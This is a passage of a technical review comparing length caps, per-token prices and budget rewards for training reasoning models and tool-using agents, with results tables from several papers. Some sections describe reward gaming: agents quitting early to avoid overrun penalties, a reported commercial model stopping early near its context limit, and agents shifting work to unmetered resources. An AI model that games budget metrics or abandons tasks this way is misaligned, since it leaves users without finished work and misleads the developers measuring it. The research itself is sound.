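| Original model | 5,176 | 3,019 | 8,140 | 51.1 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 3,484 | 1,767 | 6,122 | 48.4 |
| Budget of 2,000 | 2,462 | 1,556 | 3,976 | 50.3 |
| Budget of 1,750 | 2,410 | 1,516 | 3,803 | 49.1 |
| Budget of 1,500 | 2,119 | 1,353 | 3,458 | 48.3 |
| Budget of 1,000 | 1,643 | 1,049 | 2,665 | 47.1 |

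During training, mean length fell below each budget and then stayed close to it, because the update rule keeps changing the multiplier until mean length equals the budget, unless the multiplier settles at zero or at its ceiling. Average lengths on the benchmarks are higher, partly because AIME counts for a quarter of the average. Changing the step size $\eta$ tenfold moved the average length by less than 4%, so the budget is the only setting that needs much thought.

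The 2,000-token budget reduced token use by 52% and accuracy by less than one percentage point. Ordinary GRPO under the same 4,000-token cap used more tokens and solved fewer problems. Training with a budget shortened responses to the easier MATH problems and the harder AIME problems by similar proportions. AIME responses were 2.7 times as long as MATH responses before training and 2.5 to 2.6 times as long afterwards, at every budget.

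The savings extended to GPQA, LSAT and MMLU, where the model averaged 1,196 tokens, 44% fewer than after ordinary GRPO. Average accuracy was 31.7%, compared with 32.3% after ordinary GRPO. This small gap is only limited evidence that the model kept its ability, because both models were close to guessing on two of the three tests. On the third, MMLU, both scored about 43%, and average length fell from 719 to 497 tokens.

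### What happened under a linear cost

The textbook method penalizes every token, including those within the budget. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried it with a budget of 1,500 tokens, DeepScaleR-1.5B's responses became extremely short early in training and its reward dropped sharply. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did worse with a budget of 550 tokens, as its training accuracy fell from 40% to 8% and its responses averaged fewer than 10 tokens.

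Both models recovered, because the multiplier falls whenever mean length is below the budget. Once the multiplier reaches zero, the model trains on correctness alone and learns to reason at length again. But DeepScaleR-1.5B then averaged 3,281 tokens on the benchmarks, only slightly fewer than after ordinary GRPO, while the version penalized only above the budget averaged 2,119. The Qwen model finished with almost the same length and accuracy under either penalty.

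Penalizing only tokens above the budget avoids the collapse, but it gives the agent no reason to save tokens below the budget. In the two-task example, with a budget of 1,777 tokens, an ideal agent would then use all 1,777 on easy tasks. That leaves no unused tokens for hard tasks, so the multiplier has to rise until the agent stops at 1,777 on those too. The average budget then acts as a hard cap, and the success rate falls from 79% to 74%.

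The paper proves that this change to the cost can lower the success rate by at most $\bar B/L_{\max}$. But with a budget of 2,000 tokens and a cap of 4,000, that bound is 50 percentage points, which is too loose to be of much practical use. The trained model did much better than the ideal agent in the example, writing well under 2,000 tokens on MATH and well over 2,000 on AIME. As with truncation, training apparently didn't push the model hard enough to make it fill the free allowance on easy problems.

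The researchers also tried fixed multipliers with a budget of 1,000. Values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05 gave average lengths of 3,396, 2,897 and 1,528 tokens, with accuracies of 46.8%, 45.6% and 41.5%. The adjustable multiplier achieved 47.1% with 1,643 tokens, and they conclude that adjustment is essential. In theory, a fixed multiplier at the right level should do just as well, so the advantage probably comes from what happens during training. An adjustable multiplier can drop to zero for a while and let accuracy recover, whereas a fixed one keeps the penalty in place throughout.

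### Penalties relative to other answers

A price per token requires the developer to choose a number that suits problems of very different lengths. Arora and Zanette avoid this by comparing each correct response with the other correct responses to the same problem:

$$r = c\left[1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{n - \mu}{s}\right)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct responses' lengths, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. For a response of average length, the penalty for one more token is about $\alpha/(4s)$. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, that is 0.00025 if $s$ is 200 tokens and 0.000025 if $s$ is 2,000. Correct responses to hard problems tend to vary more in length, so their penalty per token is automatically lower.

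The method shortened responses most on easy problems. Compared with training on correctness alone, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 reduced length by 77% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and by 22% on AIME. The original model reasoned for more than a page when asked for the sum of 1 and 1, while a trained one answered within a few tokens. On MATH, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 cut a 7-billion-parameter model's responses from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lowered its accuracy by one percentage point. Training took only 100 steps on 3,200 problems.

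Arora and Zanette prove that the best policy under their reward is as accurate as the best policy without a penalty. But they assume that the model can learn to answer every problem correctly every time. A real model sometimes has to choose between a short answer that often fails and a long one that fails less often.

A relative penalty also favours shorter responses no matter how short they already are. If every response to a problem becomes half as long, $n$, $\mu$ and $s$ all halve and the rewards don't change. The penalty therefore rewards a response for being shorter than others to the same problem, even if the model uses no fewer tokens overall. The pressure to shorten continues until short answers fail often enough to outweigh it.

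Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used another relative penalty. As Liu, Zhou and colleagues describe it, each response receives a length score based on the shortest and longest responses in its group:

$$\ell = 0.5 - \frac{n - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}$$

A correct response receives a reward of $1 + \ell$. A wrong response receives the smaller of $\ell$ and 0, so being short can help it avoid a penalty but never earns it a bonus. The value of $\ell$ differs by 1 between the shortest and longest responses in a group, however similar their lengths. If a group's responses range from 1,000 to 1,010 tokens, the shortest receives 1.5 and the longest 0.5 when both are correct. When every response in a group is wrong, the penalty still favours the shorter half. Liu, Zhou and colleagues argue that this could push the model towards short wrong answers, although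 they did not test Kimi's reward.

When they tested Arora and Zanette's reward on the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, total reward rose early in training while accuracy fell, because shorter answers gained more reward than the additional mistakes lost. Accuracy on MATH-500 ended between 74% and 78%, down from 84%. On AIME, where the original model scored 28.9%, results ranged from 25.0% to 30.2%. The model's answers had become too short on problems that were easier for it.

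The size of the penalty had surprisingly little effect. Over an eightfold range of $\alpha$, average length on MATH-500 stayed between 1,069 and 1,228 tokens, and the smallest penalty produced the lowest accuracy. The training algorithm may explain this.

### Why small penalties can have large effects

Arora and Zanette show what GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation does when all the responses to a problem are correct. If the rewards are spread evenly between $1 - \alpha$ and 1, their standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$ and the shortest response is $\alpha/2$ above the average. Its advantage is

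$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$$

for any $\alpha$. A tiny penalty therefore pushes towards brevity on these problems as strongly as a large one. When Arora and Zanette tried this normalisation, length and accuracy both fell quickly, so they left it out. Liu, Zhou and colleagues used GRPO, and if they kept its usual normalisation, their results are partly a test of a choice that the method's inventors had rejected.

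The same thing happens on problems where every response is wrong. Under a length penalty, the rewards for those responses differ only because of length, and GRPO magnifies even small differences until they count as much as the difference between right and wrong. The model then learns to stop sooner on the problems where it most needs to continue. This probably contributed to the collapse under LACONIC's linear cost.

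Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, compared 11 rewards on Qwen3-1.7B, training each for up to 1,200 steps. They report that all eight runs with a continuous length term for wrong answers collapsed, while only one of six other runs did. The simplest of the rewards that collapsed was a plain price:

$$r = c - 0.3\,\frac{n}{8192}$$

or about 0.00004 per token. The table gives results on MATH-500, with the average reward worked out from the formula.

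| Training step | Tokens | Accuracy (%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,553 | 88.8 | 0.68 |
| 400 | 3,279 | 86.8 | 0.75 |
| 1,200 | 561 | 68.0 | 0.66 |

At step 400 the per-token price was working as intended, cutting token use by 41% and accuracy by two percentage points. Further training produced a policy that earned less reward, even after counting the tokens it saved. This collapse happened because the training algorithm overshot the better policy, not because the price was too high. It therefore differs from the collapse that theory predicts, in which an agent gives up because the token penalty for an attempt exceeds the expected reward.

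Lee and colleagues blame the collapse on the length term applied to wrong answers, and report that a weight of only 0.01 was enough to cause it. The evidence is less clear than it seems, because the reward formula given for the three runs with small weights penalizes a wrong answer less the longer it is. The explanation requires the opposite, so the sign must be wrong in one or the other. The advantages also can't exceed about 3.9 in a group of 16, although the paper describes them as growing without limit. The danger is that they stay large even when the differences in length are small.

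Rewarding brevity only in correct answers is safer, but it can still lead to much lower accuracy. In two runs with the same reward and different random seeds, one finished with 84.4% accuracy and 2,255 tokens and the other with 59.6% and 591 tokens. Zhu and Li mention that Light-R1's developers had earlier limited the reward for short correct answers to prevent a collapse early in training.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* also penalizes length only in correct answers. It multiplies the final reward by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for each token, so a correct answer after $n$ tokens earns $\gamma^n$ and a wrong one earns 0. This creates the same incentive as a hidden cap that has the same chance of cutting off the answer at each token. The paper also analyses policies that remain optimal as $\gamma$ approaches 1. This criterion ranks policies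 by accuracy first and by length only when accuracy is equal, which comes close to the definition of restraint.

Applying the price only to correct answers also makes its effect depend on difficulty. The expected deduction per token is the price multiplied by the chance that the answer is right, so it is smaller on hard tasks. In the two-task example, a discount of 0.0001 per token on correct answers gives best lengths of about 786 tokens on easy tasks and 3,584 on hard ones, compared with 782 and 2,773 under the plain price of 0.0001.

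### A bonus for finishing within a target

Liu, Zhou and colleagues designed LASER to avoid both the harshness of truncation and the gaming of relative penalties. A correct response earns 1, plus a bonus of 0.5 if it is no longer than a target length:

$$r = c + 0.5\,c\cdot\mathbf{1}[n \le T]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[n \le T]$ is 1 when the response fits the target and 0 otherwise. The formula leaves out the method's separate deductions for wrong answers and bad formatting. The model can write up to 16,384 tokens in training, so a correct answer that exceeds the target still earns most of the reward. Once a response fits the target, making it shorter earns nothing extra.

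LASER-D sets different length targets for easy, medium and hard problems, based on how many of the model's eight attempts at each problem succeed. About every 20 training steps, it tests possible targets on a sample of about 500 problems and picks the shortest one that should still let at least one correct response finish. The calculation is based on at least six correct responses for an easy problem, three for a medium one and one for a hard one. The target for easy problems therefore has to fit only a sixth of responses, while the target for hard problems has to fit all of them.

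During training, the length target for hard problems stayed close to the 16,384-token maximum, while the target for medium problems fell from over 10,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. The target for easy problems can keep falling as the model's responses get shorter, down to a minimum the developer chooses. LASER-DE, a variant, also reduces the penalty for wrong answers that exceed the target, to encourage the model to keep exploring.

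Several of the paper's runs ended with average lengths of about 3,000 tokens across four benchmarks, so we can compare how each reward distributed those tokens.

| Reward | MATH-500, tokens | MATH-500, accuracy (%) | AIME, tokens | AIME, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation at 8,192 | 1,795 | 81.8 | 4,465 | 24.8 |
| Relative penalty, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 1,135 | 78.1 | 5,628 | 28.1 |
| LASER, target 2,048 | 1,913 | 83.6 | 4,815 | 29.2 |
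| LASER-D, minimum target 2,048 | 1,623 | 82.2 | 5,158 | 31.0 |
| LASER-DE, minimum target 2,048 | 1,456 | 83.9 | 5,263 | 31.5 |

The relative penalty shifted tokens from easy problems to hard ones, as a per-token penalty should. AIME responses became five times as long as MATH-500 responses, compared with 2.5 times under truncation. Accuracy rose on AIME but fell on MATH-500, where the penalty cut too many tokens. LASER-DE also shifted tokens from easy problems to hard ones, but without losing accuracy on MATH-500.

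Doubling LASER's target length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens left the average on MATH-500 almost unchanged, at 1,913 and 1,914 tokens, while the AIME average rose from 4,815 to 5,915. A target of 8,192 raised the MATH-500 average to 2,736 and the AIME average to 6,589, with slightly better accuracy on both. A higher target in training therefore doesn't automatically produce longer answers to easy problems, but these are separately trained models, so the results don't show how one model would react to a new limit.

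The mix of reasoning behaviours also changed as the reasoning got shorter. Liu, Zhou and colleagues used another language model to classify the steps and found that backtracking fell from over 30% of the identified behaviours to just above 10%, while the shares of verification and subgoal setting held steady or rose slightly.

### Should hard problems get a lower price?

Several researchers have since made the penalty depend on how well the model handles each problem. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) introduces a penalty that adapts to difficulty, and criticises fixed cutoffs and penalties on correct answers for treating all problems alike. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, adjust a bonus for short correct answers using records of how often a reference model solved each problem and how many tokens it needed. *CARE* (2026) bases the incentive for video-reasoning models on an estimate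 of the model's current competence.

Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, combine shaped rewards with caps. Their model begins each response by choosing to answer immediately, reason briefly or reason at length. The reward makes each of these three modes worthwhile at a different length, and each mode has its own hard cap. After training on MATH, the two shorter modes were more accurate than the extended one, which suggests that the model was using them for easier problems.

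Hard problems may not need their own per-token price, because a single price already gives them more tokens, as in the two-task example. *The Halt Vector* reports that a simple penalty applied to all problems matched or beat every per-problem budget it tested. Lee and colleagues' own method, ACOER, also cut token use most on easy problems without estimating difficulty. It gives correct answers a bonus for being short relative to a single budget for the whole training set, and that budget follows the recent average length of correct answers. The table shows ACOER's results on the five difficulty levels of MATH-500.

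| Level | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reduction | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 2,814 | 603 | 79% | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| 2 | 3,266 | 845 | 74% | 95.6 | 96.7 |
| 3 | 4,374 | 1,580 | 64% | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| 4 | 6,062 | 2,071 | 66% | 89.8 | 90.6 |
| 5 (hardest) | 8,404 | 3,986 | 53% | 78.4 | 74.6 |

Responses to the hardest problems were at first three times as long as responses to the easiest. After training with a reward for brevity, they were nearly seven times as long. This is some of the clearest evidence that such a reward can teach a model to use fewer tokens where it needs fewer. However, the model lost accuracy on the hardest level, so it shortened those responses slightly too much, and the experiment covers just one small model.

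Some developers penalise signs of overthinking instead of length. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that received less reward for a correct answer the more it used words such as "wait" and "hmm". By the end of training, its average response to a mathematics problem had 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The rates per 1,000 characters were 0.21 and 0.75, which implies that responses were also roughly 70% shorter with the penalty. This suggests that the model cut unnecessary reasoning as well as the penalised words.

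### What happens to the savings

LACONIC and ACOER both adjust the pressure on length during training. LACONIC holds mean length constant, so a model that becomes more concise faces a lower penalty and can use the tokens it saved. ACOER is instead designed to protect accuracy. It raises the weight on brevity by 2% per step, up to a maximum, while accuracy holds up, and lowers the weight by 5% when accuracy drops too far. A model that becomes more concise is therefore still pushed to shorten its output further. Zhu and Li describe an earlier method by Su and Cardie that also ties the penalty to accuracy.

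LACONIC's rule is more useful for a developer with a fixed computing budget, because mean length stays predictable on tasks like those in training. ACOER's rule is better for teaching restraint, because it doesn't give the model back the tokens it saves. But its safeguard compares accuracy only over the last 100 steps and tolerates a drop of up to two percentage points, so a slow decline could go unnoticed and add up to more than 20 percentage points over 1,200 steps. In the reported run, however, accuracy on MATH-500 ended at 88.4%, almost exactly where it began.

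How fragile per-token penalties are depends partly on the rest of the training recipe. After removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation, Arora and Zanette varied the size of their length penalty and got a smooth trade-off between length and accuracy. Only the largest penalty clearly hurt performance. Liu, Dong and colleagues likewise attribute the accuracy that models lose under truncation to poor optimisation rather than to the simplicity of the penalty. Nobody in these experiments compared a flat per-token penalty with a hard cap under such a recipe and measured how each model divided its tokens between easy and hard problems.

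## Agents that are told how many steps, calls or tokens remain

A reasoning model normally has no running count of its own tokens, so under a cap it has to leave a safety margin. An agent works in turns, and the program that runs it can report how much of the budget is left after each one. An agent that knows it has four steps left can work for three and submit on the fourth. If hard caps teach models to spend up to the limit, these agents should learn it most easily. In the most direct experiment, trained agents used more steps and tokens when they had more available, but they also solved more tasks.

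### One allowance for a whole task

An agent's allowance covers every turn of an episode, and the agent rarely knows at the start how many turns the task will take. A search that finds nothing still leaves less for the next search. Steps are easier to budget than tokens because each step lowers the remaining count by exactly one, while the agent finds out how many tokens a turn used only after writing it.

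*Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside controller that paces the model's work without teaching the model anything about budgets. The controller keeps a tree of partial attempts at a question, asks the model to score the progress of each, and picks one to extend. It picks attempt $i$ with probability proportional to $V_i^{1/r}$, where $V_i$ is the attempt's score and $r$ is the share of the budget that remains. The controller is twice as likely to extend an attempt scored 0.8 as one scored 0.4 when the budget is full, and 16 times as likely when a quarter of it is left.

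Lamb and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, asked whether an agent can instead learn to pace itself. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters in two simulated environments. In AppWorld, the agent writes Python code to operate music, payment, messaging and other apps. In BabyAI, it moves through a grid of rooms but sees only a small part of the grid. Each AppWorld agent learned to manage an allowance of either steps, tool calls or tokens, and each BabyAI agent learned to manage an allowance of turns.

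The prompt stated the total allowance, and after every turn the program added a line with the amount remaining. Each agent trained on six allowances. For AppWorld, the researchers set these from the 1st to the 90th percentile of what a model trained on task success alone used. For the larger model, this meant 10 to 29 steps, or 896 to 3,904 tokens. All the agents trained with the same variant of GRPO. Each group contained eight attempts at one task with one allowance, so the algorithm never compared runs with different allowances.

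### What each reward pays for

Let $c$ be 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, and let $u$ be its resource use divided by the allowance, so $u = 1$ means that it used exactly the whole allowance. Six of the eleven rewards in the comparison bear on the choice between caps and prices:

- Trunc is truncation: the run stops at the allowance and earns $c$.
- Gate lets the run continue but pays nothing if it exceeds the allowance: $r = c\,\mathbf{1}[u \le 1]$.
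- Gate-Neg also fines any overrun: $r = c\,\mathbf{1}[u \le 1] - \mathbf{1}[u > 1]$.
- Linear-Cost charges for use from the first action: $r = c - \min(1,\ u/2)$.
- Sigmoid-Gate charges only for the excess, on a curve that levels off at 1: $r = c + 1 - 2\sigma(2\max(u-1,\,0))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.
- Dual combines a fine for any overrun with a charge that grows with its size: $r = c - \Lambda\,\mathbf{1}[u>1] - \tfrac12\min(\max(u-1,\,0),\,1)$.

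The fine $\Lambda$ in Dual works like the multiplier in dual ascent. Each allowance has its own fine, between 0 and 0.5, which the training program raises when more than 5% of episodes with that allowance overrun and lowers when fewer do. An agent therefore can't make up for overrunning tight allowances by complying with generous ones, as it could under an average budget.

The table shows what a run earns under five of these rewards, with Dual's fine at its maximum.

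| Outcome | Gate | Gate-Neg | Linear-Cost | Sigmoid-Gate | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with half the allowance | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Success with all of it | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Success with 1.5 times as much | 0 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Failure with all of it | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure with 1.5 times as much | 0 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.46 | −0.75 |

Only Linear-Cost distinguishes the first two rows. The others, including Trunc, count as caps for this question because they give no reward for unused allowance. Linear-Cost also brings back the incentive to give up. An attempt that will use the whole allowance incurs a penalty of 0.5, so it is worth making only if its chance of success is above one half.

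### Success within the allowance

Lamb and colleagues measured how often each agent completed a task without exceeding its allowance. At each allowance, they calculated how far each reward fell short of the best one, and they averaged these shortfalls over eight settings (two model sizes, each with three resources in AppWorld and one in BabyAI).

| Reward | Mean shortfall (percentage points) | Within two points of the best (% of allowances) |
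|---|---|---|
| Dual | 2.92 | 38.8 |
| Gate | 3.33 | 39.8 |
| Linear-Cost | 3.75 | 39.3 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 3.82 | 36.9 |
| Gate-Neg | 6.00 | 26.0 |
| Trunc | 7.56 | 20.5 |

Gate, the plainest cap, and Linear-Cost, the plainest price, differ by 0.42 points, which is far too little to mean anything. The researchers used one random seed for most comparisons, and when they retrained with two more seeds under another of the rewards, the three runs differed by around ten points at intermediate allowances. The near-tie is still mildly encouraging for prices. The measure gives no credit for unspent allowance, so it should favour a cap, yet charging for every unit apparently reduced success little or not at all.

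The gap between Gate and Trunc is ten times as large, although both reward only success within the allowance. This is probably because only Gate trains the agent on what it does after the limit. How a developer enforces a cap may therefore matter more to success than whether the reward sets a cap or a penalty for each unit used.

Training with almost any of these rewards works better than only stating the limit in the prompt. With 36 steps allowed, more than in any training episode, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model completed only 37% of AppWorld tasks within the limit, and the untrained 4-billion-parameter model completed 19%. The model trained on task success alone did better than the untrained models but worse than those trained with the stronger budget rewards, even though it received the same messages about its remaining allowance.

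### Keeping to a limit that nobody enforces

Natural compliance is the share of runs that end within the token allowance when nothing cuts them off, whether or not the agent completes the task. For the untrained 9-billion-parameter model, it was below half at every allowance. Training with the stronger budget rewards raised it substantially, and Gate-Neg generally raised it most.

Gate-Neg agents seem to comply partly by quitting. Suppose that one more action would complete the task in time with probability $p$ and would otherwise exceed the allowance. Under Gate, acting earns $p$ on average and stopping unfinished earns 0, so the agent should always act. Gate-Neg adds a penalty of 1 for exceeding the allowance, so acting earns $p - (1-p)$ on average and the agent should act only if $p$ is above one half. Lamb and colleagues also suspect that the penalty makes agents hesitate near the limit,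 which would explain both Gate-Neg's high compliance and why its shortfall is nearly twice Gate's.

Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent, reported similar behaviour in 2025 from a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model tended to rush or stop early when it seemed to estimate that its context window, the maximum amount of text it can work with at once, was running out. This was a developer's observation rather than a controlled test. Stopping early in this way isn't restraint, because the task is unfinished. A simple way to check why an agent stopped is to tell it that it has more room. If it then continues, it stopped because of the limit rather than because it had finished.

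No reward produced perfect compliance, and the researchers advise developers who have a strict limit to keep a cutoff as well. Overruns by agents trained with Gate or Gate-Neg were usually comparatively small, although neither reward penalises a large overrun more than a small one.

The effect of this training also carried over to new tasks. Lamb and colleagues took the AppWorld agents trained on step allowances and tested them, without retraining, on 3,116 scenarios from ASTRA, a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks involving email, calendars and contacts. The allowances ranged from 2 to 14 steps, mostly lower than any used in training. The agents trained with the stronger budget rewards kept to the allowance more often and completed more tasks within it than the untrained models or those trained on success alone. The new setup was fairly similar to the training setup, since the researchers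 adapted ASTRA to AppWorld's Python interface and kept the same message about the step allowance.

### More allowance, more spending

Lamb and colleagues come close to testing whether agents spend more when the allowance rises but the task stays the same. They plot the larger model's average spending in AppWorld by task difficulty and stated allowance. Under step and token allowances, the budget-trained agents generally spent more when tasks were harder and when the allowance was larger. The effect of the allowance was clearest on hard tasks. Under call allowances, spending rose sharply with difficulty but hardly changed with the allowance. The model trained only on success spent about the same at every allowance.

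The model trained on success alone had the same numbers in its prompt, but they didn't affect how much it used, so the other agents must have learned from the reward to adjust their use to the allowance. The training allowances ranged from less than the success-only model used in nearly all its runs to more than it used in about 90% of them, so the agents could have learned this in either of two ways. They may have learned to cut back when the allowance was small and otherwise work as usual, which is the purpose of a limit. Or they may have learned to use more when it was large, which would be saturation. Comparing a budget-trained agent that has a generous allowance with the success-only model on the same tasks would show whether the budget-trained agent uses more.

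Even if agents did spread out their work, the extra steps would not necessarily be wasted. When the researchers counted every success, in time or not, agents that used more of a resource generally completed more tasks, at both model sizes and for all three resources. The standard AppWorld instructions also ask agents to look at some extra data and verify their findings before acting, so a careful agent can use spare steps.

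These gains can fade quickly. In *DeskCraft* (2026), a benchmark of professional desktop software, Kimi-K2.6 had completed 17.0% of tasks by step 25, 34.3% by step 100 and 35.7% by step 181. It completed nothing more after step 200, although it was allowed 300 steps. Each extra step added about 0.23 percentage points between steps 25 and 100, but less than 0.02 between steps 100 and 181. Evidence of waste would have to come from cases where extra steps add little, such as tasks that an agent already solves reliably in 15 steps. If the agent takes 25 steps on those tasks when it is allowed 29, the extra ten are saturation.

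Lamb and colleagues describe the spending of the budget-trained agents as a group and don't compare Linear-Cost with the cap-like rewards. That comparison would be hard to interpret, because Linear-Cost's penalty per unit shrinks as the allowance grows. The penalty is $1/(2B)$, where $B$ is the allowance, so it is 0.05 per step when the agent has 10 steps and only 0.017 when it has 29. In the two-task example, raising the allowance from 1,777 tokens to 4,000 would lengthen the best response under Linear-Cost from 576 tokens to 738 on easy tasks and from 704 to 2,326 on hard ones. Under Gate, an agent with perfect control would go from 1,777 to 4,000 on both. Spending that rises mainly on hard tasks would therefore be expected under Linear-Cost, but a cap would also produce it if training put only weak pressure on easy tasks.

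Call use may have followed the allowance less closely because of the prompt. The message about call allowances includes warnings against making a call "just in case" or looking anything up twice, while the one about steps has an instruction to plan how best to use them. But the message about tokens also has an instruction to be brief, and token use rose with the allowance anyway. Alternatively, an AppWorld task may need a fairly fixed number of calls, whereas an agent can always find more to think about. The researchers didn't vary the prompts, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

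In one BabyAI run, an agent trained with Sigmoid-Gate had seven turns to open two doors. It estimated that it would need at most five and finished in four, although there was no penalty for using more.

### Moving work to whatever is free

When their steps were limited, the budget-trained agents saved steps by putting several tool calls into one block of code. Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate and Dual made about 1.9 calls per step with 10 steps allowed and 1.5 to 1.6 with 32, while the success-only model made about one call per step at every allowance.

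The prompt told every agent to batch calls within a step, and the untrained model already made about 1.45 calls per step with 15 steps available. Training on success alone removed this habit, while training with a step limit strengthened it, presumably because only the step limit made steps scarce. The increase under tight limits may be somewhat exaggerated, because these averages include only runs that finished within the allowance, and runs that batch their calls are more likely to finish in 10 steps.

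Batching helps if the developer wants to reduce steps, because each step means waiting for the model. It saves nothing if the developer pays for each call. In BabyAI, an agent can also send several moves in one turn, but it makes them without seeing where each one leads, and a single unrecognised move cancels the whole block. Step and call allowances also don't count thinking, which can run up to 768 tokens for the larger model. An agent that looks frugal by one measure may just be using more of another resource, and Lamb and colleagues tested only one limit at a time.

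One remedy is to limit each resource separately. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains a model to tutor students, sets a budget of 150 tokens per turn for what the student sees and another of 512 for private reasoning. Exceeding either budget reduces the reward, so the tutor can't skip reasoning to make room for a longer lecture. The method also weights each turn by its number of tokens so that the tutor can't hide one long lecture among many short filler turns.

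Another remedy is to measure tokens and tool calls together in money. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds the cost of an agent's tokens, at the provider's prices, to a flat $0.001 for every search or page visit. One of its search agents cost 9.9 cents per question and made 15.6 calls, which accounted for only about 16% of the total. A cap on calls would limit the rest only indirectly, through the text that each call adds for the model to read.

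### Search agents that leave most of their allowance unused

The same paper shows the opposite extreme from saturation in existing models given no further training. Liu, Wang and colleagues gave these models a search engine and a page reader for hard web research. The standard agent saw no count of its remaining calls. The table shows what Gemini-2.5-Pro did on BrowseComp, a set of questions that need persistent searching, when it could use each tool up to 10, 30 or 100 times.

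| Uses allowed per tool | Searches | Pages read | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.87 | 0.60 | 10.3 |
| 30 | 13.77 | 1.33 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 14.24 | 1.36 | 12.6 |

When allowed 100 uses of each tool, the agent used only 14% of its searches and just over 1% of its page visits. It reached 50 searches on fewer than 1% of questions. Gemini-2.5-Flash searched about twice as often but still used only 30 of its 100 searches.

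This is poor evidence of restraint, because the agent was wrong seven times out of eight. The researchers report that it stopped either because it treated its answer as good enough or because it was stuck. More work would have helped. They also built a system that plans around the remaining budget, checks each proposed answer and starts again if the check fails. Using the whole budget worked better on these hard questions. Within the same limits, the system reached 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer to pass its check, and 24.6% when it kept making new attempts until the budget ran out.

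A simpler change was to show the standard agent its used and remaining calls after every tool response and ask it to make the best use of them. With a limit of 100 calls, this raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. With a limit of 10, the agent that saw its count reached 12.8%, about the same as the agent without a count at a limit of 100, and made 40% fewer searches.

The researchers repeated the comparison with Gemini-2.5-Flash on customer-service conversations and with Gemini-3-Flash-Preview on repairs to real software. Here the limit applied to all tool calls combined.

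| Task | Calls allowed | Calls used, no count | Success, no count (%) | Calls used, count shown | Success, count shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 10 | 6.29 | 47.8 | 5.38 | 55.5 |
| Customer service | 30 | 6.59 | 59.0 | 6.66 | 61.4 |
| Customer service | 50 | 6.59 | 59.0 | 6.82 | 63.2 |
| Software repair | 50 | 46.0 | 36.8 | 45.7 | 55.4 |
| Software repair | 70 | 53.6 | 63.0 | 55.1 | 70.0 |

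When the customer-service agent's visible limit rose from 30 calls to 50, it made only 0.16 more calls per conversation, so it did not expand its use to fill the larger allowance. The software agent used 91% of its calls with a limit of 50 and 79% with a limit of 70, but its limit was clearly binding, since the extra calls raised its success rate by about 15 points. With 50 calls, showing the agent the count raised success by almost 19 points without any increase in calls, so the agent evidently used its calls better. One likely reason is that an agent submits its repair in time when it can see that it is nearing the limit.

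These models had no training on call limits in the experiment, so the results don't show what caps teach. But they provide a baseline by showing that models can leave a large remaining allowance unused even when they are told about it. If an agent uses its full allowance after training with a cap, it probably learned to do so during that training.

### Cost rewards in released models

Two of the rewards in the Apple and Oxford comparison come from much larger models. Lamb and colleagues took one, Gate-Neg, from *Kimi K3* (2026), the report on Moonshot AI's 2.8-trillion-parameter model. They say Moonshot trained a separate expert for each level of effort on agent tasks, using a reward that drops all at once rather than gradually, and then trained a single model to imitate the experts. Diogenes / Oratis, in study notes also called *Kimi K3*, count nine experts, one for each combination of domain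 and effort.

Linear-Cost comes from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, which applies its charge to single answers and to agent tasks with many turns. The prompt states an effort level $b$ between 1 and 100, and the deduction for $\ell$ reasoning tokens is

$$\min\left\{C_{\max},\ k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L}\right\}, \qquad k(b) = k_0\,e^{-(b - b_{\min})/s}$$

where $L$ is a reference length, $k_0$ is the rate at the lowest effort level $b_{\min}$, and $s$ sets how quickly the price falls. GRPO compares responses only with others at the same effort level. Raising the effort by $s$ divides the price by about 2.7. In the two-task example, that would lengthen the best response by 200 tokens on easy tasks and 2,000 on hard ones, so a user who asks for more effort gets most of it where it is useful.

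Unlike Linear-Cost, this reward bases the token penalty on the effort the user requests and contains no allowance for the agent to use up. The formula penalizes reasoning tokens but not tool calls, so an agent could replace one with the other, the kind of substitution that step limits produced. Once the deduction reaches $C_{\max}$, further tokens add no penalty, so the agent has no incentive to end a run that has already gone on too long. A deployment guide to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* says that effort levels of 60 to 80 keep most of the accuracy of level 100 while using well under half the tokens.

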